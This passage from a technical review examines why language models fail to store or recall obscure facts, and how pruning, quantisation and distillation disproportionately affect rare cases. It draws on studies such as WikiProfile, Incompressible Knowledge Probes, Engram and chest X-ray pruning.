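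Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models by teaching them to match made-up names with random digits. As with Qwen3.5-2B, they trained only a small set of added weights. When they taught Qwen3-8B more pairs, its error on those pairs rose towards 90%, the rate expected from guessing. A larger set of added weights delayed the rise. When they tested another model on names it had never seen, its error stayed near 90% throughout.

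As the number of pairs increased, that second model also began to fail on reworded questions before it failed on questions in the original wording. Some of its wrong answers were therefore about facts it had stored and could still produce when asked in the original wording.

### Random facts, a closed world and equal shares

Real facts are less random than these. Wang and colleagues found that when several questions depended on one underlying fact, the models could handle more questions before their errors rose. Regularities also let a model easily reject many falsehoods, such as a birth date in 1750 for a living person. In Guo and Li's theorem, which applies after such statements have been ruled out, the model accepts a random selection of the remaining falsehoods. A scanner's wrong digit resembles the original, but the theorem does not predict that a model's false statement will be close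 to the truth.

The closed world, in which the model has seen every true statement, is also unrealistic. Guo and Li chose it to rule out missing evidence as a cause, so any remaining errors must come from limited memory. Their result shows that limited memory is enough to produce confident falsehoods, but it doesn't show what share of a real model's hallucinations limited memory explains.

The theorem also treats all facts alike, and a code that is best on average may give no control over which facts are recalled correctly. With 160 bits and 500 facts, storing 48 facts exactly and guessing the rest would leave 81% of the answers wrong. The code behind the 65% figure does better by spreading its bits over all 500 facts, and it gets right whichever answers it can fit most easily.

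By the same formula, extra protection for a few more important facts takes little memory from the rest. Suppose a model has 6.6 bits for each of 10,000 facts, and 100 of these facts concern dangerous drug interactions. Giving those 100 facts 19.9 bits each would reduce their rate of false acceptance from 1% to one in a million, while the rate for the other 9,900 would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%. To use its memory this way, the model would have to recognise when a question concerns a drug interaction, and its training would have to penalise errors on those questions more heavily.

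## Obscure facts in the largest language models

PopQA's popularity thresholds fit a pattern that Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023, in which a model's accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that mention the question's subject. In the same year, Mallen and colleagues found that models were reliable only about popular subjects and needed to consult documents for the rest. Larger models did better on rare facts, so researchers usually attribute these results to limited capacity.

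Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the largest models have stored most rare facts but often cannot produce them when asked.

### Wikipedia facts with and without their context

Their test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished last sentence with a question. They switched off thinking, the intermediate text that many models write before answering. The model responded eight times to each version, and a fact counted as encoded if more than half of the responses to either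 version were right.

The test for recall was stricter. Without seeing the passage, the model had to answer two differently worded questions about the bassist and two reverse questions about the band. A fact counted as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on each of the four.

The strongest of the 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. In the open Gemma 3 family, going from one billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts not encoded from 85% to 23%, but raised the share encoded and not recalled.

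Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with thinking, if encoded | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Without thinking, the model both encoded and recalled about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones (the product of the first two rows). If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so nearly all of the gap arose at recall.

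In the larger models, 40–50% of the facts that failed the recall test were missed only on the reverse questions. A model could name a band's bassist, for example, but could not name the band when given the bassist. When given four options to choose from, most models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones. Rewording a question made no significant difference.

### What completing a passage shows

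A model might complete a passage by guessing. To reduce this risk, Calderon and colleagues used a language model to filter out facts that seemed guessable from the context. If a passage still narrows the answer to ten equally likely names, a guess is right only a tenth of the time, too rarely to meet their threshold for counting the fact as encoded. The smallest Gemma model encoded only about 15% of the facts, so the passages do not make most of the answers obvious, but larger models are also better at guessing. Testing models on articles about events after their training ended would show how often the passage alone is enough.

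Partial storage is harder to rule out. Suppose the answer is one of 256 equally likely names, which takes 8 bits to specify, and the passage narrows it to four. The model then needs only two bits from its weights, provided they distinguish those four names. Without the passage, the same two bits would still leave 64 names. The fact would count as encoded but not recalled, even though the model had stored only a quarter of the information. A multiple-choice question with four options also requires only two bits.

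The results with thinking are the best evidence that many of the facts were fully stored. A model that thinks before answering can draw only on the question and its own weights, so if it reliably gives an answer that it could not have guessed or worked out, the answer must have been in the weights. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. The models' answers also became more consistent, so thinking did more than produce a wider variety of guesses. The test cannot show whether the facts that thinking did not recover were only partly stored or were fully stored but not recalled.

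The choice of facts also limits the conclusion. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that the test would work on small models too. Even the rare facts in WikiProfile come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers probably include in training data, perhaps more than once.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li, looks for facts that models do not know, using 1,400 questions such as when a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question is in tier 3 if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly but one with 7.6 billion does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six models answered correctly.

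Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models. Among the mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token. This suggests that facts are spread across all the experts.

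This regularity is partly a result of the test's design. Li sorted the questions by the size of model that could answer them and dropped those that a smaller landmark model got right but a larger one got wrong, so scores are likely to rise with model size.

His comparison over time is more informative. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy on obscure facts at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Scores at a given size on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have therefore got much better reasoning from the same number of parameters, but no detectable improvement in recall of obscure facts.

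In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, the users Sturb and LawrenceC reran the first version of Li's analysis. They judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code scored small models more generously than the paper described. Li had also used the test to estimate the size of closed models, and the corrections lowered the estimates for the largest from around ten trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, and his revised version gives wide ranges instead, such as 1.5 to 15 trillion for GPT-5.5. The finding that recall had not improved over time held in all of Sturb and LawrenceC's checks.

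A limit on storage would explain that finding, but so might an increase in refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%. Li gives no credit for a refusal, and the newer model's overall score was 21.5 points lower. If newer open models also refuse more often, their scores may understate improvements in their factual knowledge.

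The effect of thinking on these questions is clearer evidence that the models lack the facts. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points. The benefit was greatest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, where the best models answered only 22–28% of the questions. If the models had stored most tier 7 facts but failed to recall them, thinking should have helped them recall some.

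Li also found that a fact can be obscure even when its subject is famous. For the most prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year 47% of the time. For the least prominent, the figures were 30% and 26%. Texts that mention a famous bridge always name it but rarely give the year it opened.

### References on common and rare topics

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of model size and rarity together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared the titles, authors, years and other details of 8,913 references with real publications. Each reference's score, from 0 to 1, was its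 accuracy multiplied by its relevance to the topic. One of the researchers co-founded the service, but the other four checked it against human judgements and found that it never accepted an invented reference as real.

For 16 models of known size that use all their weights for every token, Smith and colleagues fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that rises from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores that the formula predicts.

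| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Model size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in the scores, and size explains more than topic. Models of the same size from different developers sometimes differed considerably.

According to the formula, a topic with a tenth as many works needs a model only about twice as large to reach the same score. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, a fact ten times rarer needed a model about seven times larger. This is probably because Smith and colleagues counted works on a topic, not mentions of each work. A larger field has more papers, but each paper isn't necessarily mentioned more often. Also, a list of ten papers on climate change can include just the most famous ones, whereas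 ten on rural school dropout make up nearly a third of the works on that topic in the catalogue.

The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less famous papers. The smallest models filled gaps in their recall with common patterns. For example, Qwen3 8B listed a first author called Smith for all 24 topics.

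The largest open model tested, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, still some 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both figures come from extending the curve far beyond the models used to fit it.

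Smith and colleagues attribute the curve to superposition. In their account, a concept's signal grows with its frequency in the training data, while interference from other concepts shrinks as the model grows. A rare fact could therefore have a signal too weak to detect. They acknowledge that their data fit this account but do not rule out others. The test also cannot show whether a model failed to store a paper or stored it but could not recall it when given only the topic.

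### How the results fit together

WikiProfile's 95–98% and the 22–28% in Li's top tier come from very different sets of facts. Calderon and colleagues selected facts that models probably had encoded, while Li selected facts that models had failed to give. The same model could produce both results if it had encoded nearly everything in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, though some of it was hard to recall, but had never stored most facts that appear in only a few documents.

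The older explanation still holds for small models. In the Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters, rare facts were often not encoded at all. As models grow, the facts they fail to store become more obscure, and a larger share of their errors on moderately rare facts comes from failing to recall facts they have stored. Giving models the source text around Li's hardest questions, using WikiProfile's method, would test this directly. The figures do not cover models released after about June 2026.

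A fact can also get lost as the model generates its answer. Badhe and colleagues point out that common methods for choosing the next token exclude tokens with low probability. If the right answer is among them, the model will never give it, even though it has some information about the fact.

None of the three studies weights errors by importance, so a wrong founding year counts as much as a wrong medical fact would. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases, even when the prompt included the patient's relevant signs and symptoms. Those errors could do serious harm. But to show whether models retain important facts better than unimportant ones, a study would need to compare rare diseases with trivia that is equally rare in the training text.

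### Thinking, retrieval and separate memories

Thinking before answering is the most direct way to help a model recall facts that it has stored but cannot readily retrieve. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that it led models to correct answers they would otherwise almost never give, even to simple questions that need no step-by-step reasoning. One reason is that a model may write down related facts, which then serve as cues, much like the passages in WikiProfile. But it may invent some of these facts, which makes a wrong final answer more likely. Favouring lines of thought whose factual statements were true improved accuracy.

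*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models on general-knowledge questions and found that, by default, they did not reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, could improve this reasoning. Thinking also takes time and computation. In WikiProfile, the strongest models could recall 10–20% of the facts only by thinking, so to recall them a model would have to think about every question or recognise which ones required it.

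Retrieval systems can supply facts that the model never stored by searching a collection of documents and placing the relevant passages in the model's context. Smith and colleagues recommend this for the rarest topics. It can also help with facts that the model has encoded but cannot recall. However, retrieval works only if the collection contains the fact and the search finds it. If the model controls when to search, it may also skip the search because it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

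Developers can instead keep rare facts inside the model but in separate weights. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) combined a small language model with a large bank of memory blocks. They sorted 3.2 billion training documents by topic into 16 groups, then split each group into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. Each group has its own block of weights. For a question about chemistry, the system loads only the blocks for the matching groups, which add about 10% to the parameters in use.

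The researchers tested this on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct number for only 17% of the elements that its training text mentioned least. With memory blocks, the figure rose to 83%. All 118 atomic numbers take fewer than 850 bits in total, and at 2 bits per parameter the ordinary model could hold nearly three billion bits. It therefore had room for them, but training either filled that room with more common material or overwrote what the model had learned.

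Pouransari and colleagues favour the second explanation. Only documents on similar subjects, about one in 65,536, update a block for one of the narrowest groups, so unrelated text cannot overwrite it. Huang and colleagues measured this kind of interference between common and rare tasks. But the memory bank also adds many parameters, so the improvement could come from extra capacity as well as from the separation.

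*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, Engram, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Engram turns the last few tokens, such as the parts of a name, into row numbers in very large tables. The model adds the vectors stored in those rows to its activations, giving them less weight if they do not fit the context. Enlarging the tables adds no computation per token, and rarely used rows can sit on slower, cheaper storage.

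Cheng and colleagues kept the total parameter count and computation fixed, and varied how they divided the inactive parameters between experts and tables. Models performed best with about 20–25% of the inactive parameters in the tables. At 27 billion parameters, Engram improved scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 5.0 points on BBH, a reasoning test. The researchers think that with the tables, the early layers no longer need to piece together familiar names and phrases. According to *EngramEdit* (2026), switching off the tables severely damages factual knowledge but largely preserves the ability to reason about text in the context.

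These benchmark averages do not show whether rare facts benefit. Different phrases can also share a row, and training would probably fit that row mainly to the more common one. Engram reduces the problem by looking up each phrase in several tables that number the phrases differently.

Storing facts in a database outside the model avoids this competition. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) moves facts from the training text into a database and inserts lookup requests where the facts are needed. The training loss excludes the values the database returns, so the model learns to look facts up instead of memorising them. *KARLA* (2026) applies a similar idea for organisations that already have a database of facts and want a model to answer from it.

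A database entry takes up the same space however often the web mentions the fact, so the database's owner can choose entries by importance instead of frequency. Someone still has to make that choice, and *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models* notes that researchers have hardly explored which facts to move out of the weights or when a model should look them up.

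## Pruned and quantised models

The gaps described so far arise while a model learns. Developers can create more when they shrink a trained model to run it on cheaper hardware. These gaps are easier to study, because researchers can ask the original and the shrunken model the same question and see which answers change.

Developers mainly use three methods to compress models. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. The simplest version removes the weights closest to zero, and harsher versions delete whole layers. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to give each possible next token about the same probability as the original model, the teacher.

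All three aim for a low average error. As Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACE-Compression*, the pruning method SparseGPT takes a layer's weights W and the inputs X that the layer receives on a sample of text. It then looks for weights W̃ with the required number of zeros that minimise

‖WX − W̃X‖²,

the total squared change in the layer's output. This sample, the calibration data, often consists of 128 passages or fewer. A topic that appears in none of them has no direct influence on which weights survive. Distillation likewise minimises the average difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions.

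Developers then usually check the shrunken model's average accuracy, or its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text on average.

### Images that change label

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, examined the results that make up such averages in image classifiers. They pruned networks gradually during training until 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the weights were zero. At each level they trained 30 networks from different random starting points. They also trained sets of 30 networks and quantised them afterwards. The table gives their results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs and 50,000 test images.

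| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. The significance level was 5%, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would qualify by chance. The number of affected classes was barely above that for 30% pruning and 16-bit weights, but far above it for 90% pruning. Some affected classes did better than average, although the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. On CIFAR-10, an easier test with ten classes, pruning never affected more than two.

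Quantisation caused less of this uneven damage than pruning. Reducing the weights from 32 bits to 8 saves 75% of the space, slightly more than pruning 70% of the weights, but it affected 119 classes, compared with 372 for pruning.

The last column counts what Hooker and colleagues call pruning identified exemplars. A test image is an exemplar if the most frequent label among the 30 compressed networks differs from the most frequent label among the 30 unpruned ones. This definition doesn't use the correct label, so compression may have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

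Many exemplars are probably images that fit two labels almost equally well, so two sets of 30 networks can disagree on them by chance. Rounding the weights to 16 bits left accuracy almost unchanged but still produced about 2,000 exemplars, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. The original networks also correctly classified only 40% of the exemplars found at 90% pruning, compared with 81% of the other images.

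Eighty-five volunteers examined 1,230 images to find out what the exemplars had in common. Half the images were exemplars, but the volunteers didn't know which. An image could have several of the listed properties.

| Property | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or impossible to confirm | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects in the picture | 59% | 40% |
| Class very similar to another class | 44% | 9% |
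| Blur, added text or other corruption | 14% | 14% |
| Painting, cartoon or other abstract form | 6% | 3% |

Most of these properties make an image ambiguous or its label unreliable. A desk with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse could reasonably be labelled as any of the three, and a rock crab looks much like a fiddler crab. Only the last row describes an unusual example of a class, and it covers few exemplars. The ImageNet results therefore show that pruning changes predictions on images that are hard to classify or lack a single correct label, but they provide little evidence about its effect on rare cases.

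The evidence about rarity comes from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the networks classified as blond or not blond. The exemplars from this set included a disproportionate number of faces with attributes uncommon in the training data.

### Blond men and the choice of measure

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, compared the CelebA networks' errors by sex and age. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The share of non-blond men whom the networks wrongly labelled blond rose by 50%, from 0.9% to 1.4%, while the same error among women rose by 6%, from 4.1% to 4.4%. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes".

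The rare cases, however, are the blond men themselves. The published error rates give the following results for them.

| | Blond men | Blond women |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the original networks | 62.7% | 19.1% |
| Missed after 95% pruning | 67.9% | 26.8% |
| Increase in misses | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Share of correct answers lost | 14% | 10% |

Pruning added more misses among blond women than among blond men, but it removed a larger share of the correct answers about blond men, because the original networks recognised so few of them. Most of the misses among blond men were there before pruning. Whether compression appears to hurt the rare group more than the common one therefore depends on whether a study measures the loss in percentage points or as a share of the original correct answers.

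### Rare diseases in chest X-rays

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, studied chest X-rays, where a rare condition can also be a serious one. They again trained 30 networks on each of two datasets, with 112,120 and 257,018 images, to detect about 20 conditions. The rarest condition had fewer than 100 training images and the most common had more than 70,000. They then removed the networks' smallest weights in steps of 5%.

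The networks were scored by average precision, which is high if a network ranks X-rays that show a condition above those that don't. Averaged over all conditions, the score did not fall significantly until 60–65% of the weights had been removed. The score for rare conditions generally fell by a fifth at lower levels of pruning than the score for common ones. The rank correlation between a condition's frequency and the pruning level at which its score had fallen by a fifth was 0.61 in one dataset and 0.93 in the other, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

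Rare conditions also lost a larger share of their score at 95% pruning, partly because of how the score is calculated. A network that ranks images at random has an average precision equal to the condition's frequency, so the score for a common condition has less room to fall.

Factors other than frequency also affected how scores declined. Pneumomediastinum, air trapped in the middle of the chest, is much rarer than the lung disease emphysema, but the two often occur together. Their scores declined more similarly than expected from their frequencies alone, perhaps because the networks use some of the same signs to detect both.

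The five rarest conditions were 3 to 15 times more common among the X-rays on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most. Six radiologists compared 120 of these X-rays with 120 others and found no statistically significant difference in label accuracy, image quality or difficulty. Bad labels therefore explain less of the disagreement here than in ImageNet, although a sample this small could have missed a moderate difference.

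Holste and colleagues did not weight the conditions by how dangerous it is to miss them, so their study cannot show whether pruning affects dangerous rare conditions differently from harmless ones. Evidence about cases that are both rare and consequential is even scarcer for language models. Recent comparisons of compressed language models count every wrong answer equally and do not report results for rare diseases or drug interactions separately. Their closest evidence concerns languages that make up little of the training text, where a failure affects everyone who relies on the model in that language.

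### Knowledge, reasoning and the floor under multiple choice

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared all three methods on more than 40 datasets. The table shows how much of its original performance Llama 3.1 8B kept, averaged over the tests in each category.

| Compressed version | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 100% | 96% | 87% | 100% |
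| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 100% | 90% | 81% | 89% |
| Half pruned (SparseGPT) | 86% | 74% | 48% | 88% |
| Half pruned (Wanda) | 84% | 68% | 40% | 73% |
| Distilled to half width (Minitron) | 95% | 65% | 61% | 45% |

Factual knowledge seems to survive much better than reasoning or multilingual skill. The multilingual result depends on the model, since Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93% of its multilingual score after the same Wanda pruning.

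Knowledge scores fall less partly because the tests are multiple choice, and a model that guesses among four options still gets about 25% right. After Wanda pruning, Llama's score on MMLU fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, so it kept 66% of its original score. If 25 percentage points are subtracted from both scores to account for guessing, it kept only 43%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model has to write the answer, it kept 25% of its original score.

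Difficulty matters as well as format. The distilled model kept 91% of its above-chance score on MMLU but only 67% of its score on GSM8K, a test of mathematics problems that take many steps, where an error in any step can make the final answer wrong. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern within mathematics. Quantisation barely changed results on the two easiest levels of a competition test but lowered them much more on the three harder levels.

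MMLU mostly covers material that appears in many textbooks, so it does little to test knowledge of obscure facts. Ning and colleagues tried to measure broad and long-tail knowledge separately in six models with 7 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used C-Eval, a test of academic subjects, for broad knowledge and RoleEval, which asks about particular characters, for long-tail knowledge. After compression, most models kept a larger share of their C-Eval score than of their RoleEval score. The difference was modest with 4-bit weights and larger with half the weights removed.

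This fits the idea that compression loses rare facts first, but the tests differ in topic and difficulty as well as rarity. A cleaner comparison would use questions of the same kind about subjects that differ in popularity.

### Answers a model can recognise but no longer write

A multiple-choice question also shows the model the right answer. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by asking the same questions with and without answer options. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size and the typical size of its input. The questions were in nine languages, and each came with a passage containing the answer, so the test measured reading and answering rather than facts stored in the weights.

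When the pruned model had to write its answer, its accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. Wen and colleagues then looked at the questions that the original model had answered correctly both by picking an option and by writing the answer. After pruning, the model could pick the right option but not write the answer for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. It rarely failed at both.

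In these cases the right answer usually still ranked high, with its first token at a median rank of 3.5 among the 151,936 in the vocabulary. With ten answers sampled at random per question, the compressed model got at least one right for 56.3% of the questions, almost the same as the original model's 57.0%. The answer that the compressed model rated most likely was right for 37.8% of the questions, compared with 46.9% for the original. As with facts that are encoded but not recalled, a wrong answer did not mean that the information was lost. But a user who receives ten different answers still has to find out which one is right.

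Some of the failures were mild. For the date when Europeans discovered the Azores, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which is less precise but true. Wen and colleagues counted the pruned model's answer as wrong. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the accuracy gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5, perhaps partly because the example showed how specific the answer should be.

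Other failures usually persisted when the model made more attempts. When the pruned model gave ten random answers to each question it had got wrong, they included the right one for 59% of the questions in Swahili, but for only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. The model could also recognise but not write a high share of the Bengali answers, so recognising an answer does not guarantee that the model can produce it with more attempts. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning damaged recognition at least as much as writing.

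### Opposite results on popular and obscure facts

Two studies from 2026 used PopQA's open questions about well-known and obscure subjects and reached opposite conclusions. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 compressed versions of each of three models with eight or nine billion parameters. It divided the questions into thirds by the subject's Wikipedia page views. Of the 105 compressed models, 104 kept a larger share of their original accuracy on the least popular third than on the most popular third. The same was true of 82 of them on another test, Head-to-Tail.

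Wu and colleagues conclude that compression does not preferentially erase rare knowledge. But the share of accuracy a model loses can differ from the share of stored facts it loses, because some correct answers are guesses. Suppose a model answers 16% of obscure questions and 46% of popular ones correctly, roughly the levels the study implies for Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose also that guesses account for 10 percentage points of each score, and that compression destroys half of the stored facts in both groups but doesn't affect the guesses. Accuracy would then fall by about a fifth on obscure questions, to 13%, and by about two-fifths on popular ones, to 28%, although both groups lost the same share of stored facts.

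| Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 16% | 13% | 81% |
| Popular | 46% | 28% | 61% |

Obscure knowledge would then seem to hold up better even if both groups had lost the same share of their facts. The study did not separate guesses from stored facts, so it cannot show how much of the result this explains.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compressed the Engram tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and similar tables in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which supply vectors for short sequences of tokens. They reduced the tables from 8 bits per number to about one bit and left the other weights unchanged.

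| Popularity of the subject | DeepSeek: original accuracy | Points lost | Qwen: original accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 42.2% | 6.2 | 29.5% | 3.0 |
| Second quarter | 44.2% | 4.6 | 26.9% | 3.7 |
| Third quarter | 51.7% | 3.1 | 36.3% | 2.6 |
| Highest quarter | 71.5% | 1.5 | 65.5% | 0.7 |

DeepSeek's model lost 15% of its correct answers about the least popular subjects and 2% of those about the most popular, so it lost more on obscure facts by either measure. Qwen's losses were less regular, but it too lost least on the most popular subjects. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) reports a similar pattern. One way of compressing DeepSeek's tables changed average accuracy over 40 tasks by only 0.07 points, but the PopQA errors it introduced in the Qwen model were more often about less popular subjects.

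A likely reason these results differ from those of Wu and colleagues is that the two teams compressed different parts of their models. Question format cannot explain the difference, since both teams asked open questions. According to Chen and colleagues, the tables supply many obscure facts that the rest of the model cannot recover alone. Popular facts are probably also stored in the ordinary weights, which this experiment left untouched but Wu and colleagues compressed. DeepSeek's model also answered 42% of the most obscure questions correctly before compression, so guesses probably made up a smaller part of its score.

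Compressed models' confidence scores also give little warning of new errors. Wu and colleagues found that mild compression turned 22–35% of previously correct PopQA answers into wrong ones. Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in these newly wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after the researchers adjusted the scores to match actual accuracy.

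### Where the damage occurs inside a model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, studied how quantisation affects the recall of facts in Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. Storing the weights in 8 bits by two common methods left accuracy on simple facts about the same, while storing them in 4 bits lowered it. The loss tended to be greater for kinds of facts that the original model did not answer almost perfectly, which were harder for the model but not necessarily rarer.

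The researchers scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer. After quantisation, fewer neurons contributed strongly, and the decline was greatest in the last layers. For questions that require two facts, such as where a novel's author was born, quantisation mainly damaged the first step (naming the author). Performance on that step fell by up to 30%, compared with an average of 4% on the second.

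The smaller Qwen model lost more than the larger one. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a reason why size can have the opposite effect. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information forward from earlier tokens, retrieve the right name. The researchers switched some of them off and measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. The harm to this preference is

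H = D − R − B − N,

where D is the contribution that the damaged heads no longer make. R, B and N are the amounts that the rest of the model restores. R comes from heads that normally hold back the retrieved name and now do so less, B from all other components, and N from the final rescaling of the activations.

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the same level of damage (D = 0.5). The 410-million-parameter model compensated for all of the damage, while about 0.38 remained as harm in the 12-billion-parameter model. The smaller model normally suppresses the retrieved name much more strongly, so it can compensate more by easing that suppression when the signal weakens. Quantising or pruning heads gave the same pattern.

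Gupta and colleagues matched the amount of internal damage, whereas Wang and colleagues matched the number of bits. Compressing to the same number of bits may do less internal damage in a larger model. Neither study compared rare with common cases, but a developer still cannot assume that compression that is harmless in a small model will be harmless in a larger one.

### Protecting chosen cases

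The simplest remedy is to change the calibration data. SparseGPT adds up errors over the calibration text, so including more passages of one kind gives errors on that kind more weight. Von Rad and colleagues used calibration data suited to the task and improved the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50% in relative terms. When Wen and colleagues replaced English passages with a balanced set in nine languages, the pruned model got better both at choosing the answer from a list of options and at writing it, but the average gap in favour of choosing stayed at about 44 points.

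Developers can also store some weights more precisely than others. Gupta and colleagues cite Task-Circuit Quantization, which keeps the weights that matter for a chosen task at higher precision. For tables of facts, the usual rule is to give more bits to the rows that the model reads most often. Chen and colleagues found that this does worse than choosing at random. Giving extra precision to the most frequently read rows, which covered 41% of lookups, removed only 26% of the removable error, while giving it to a random 41% of lookups removed 41%.

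This happens because the model multiplies each retrieved vector by a gate, a number that depends on the context, which also scales the rounding error. Gates tend to be small for common phrases and large for rare names. In one layer of DeepSeek's model, rows that occurred more than 1,000 times in a text sample accounted for 32% of two-token phrase lookups on PopQA but only 3.8% of those lookups' estimated effect on the output.

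Chen and colleagues therefore keep a one-bit copy of every row, use it to compute the gate, and fetch further bits only for the lookups that matter most. Reading an average of 1.5 bits per number lowered the PopQA score by about one point, and reading 2.1 bits lowered it by about 0.2 points. One-bit tables had lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by 3.9 points. One-bit rounding already had an average squared error of 26.9%, close to the theoretical minimum of 25%. The improvement comes from using extra bits where errors have the most effect. However, the gate measures a fact's effect on the model's output, not the harm a mistake would do.

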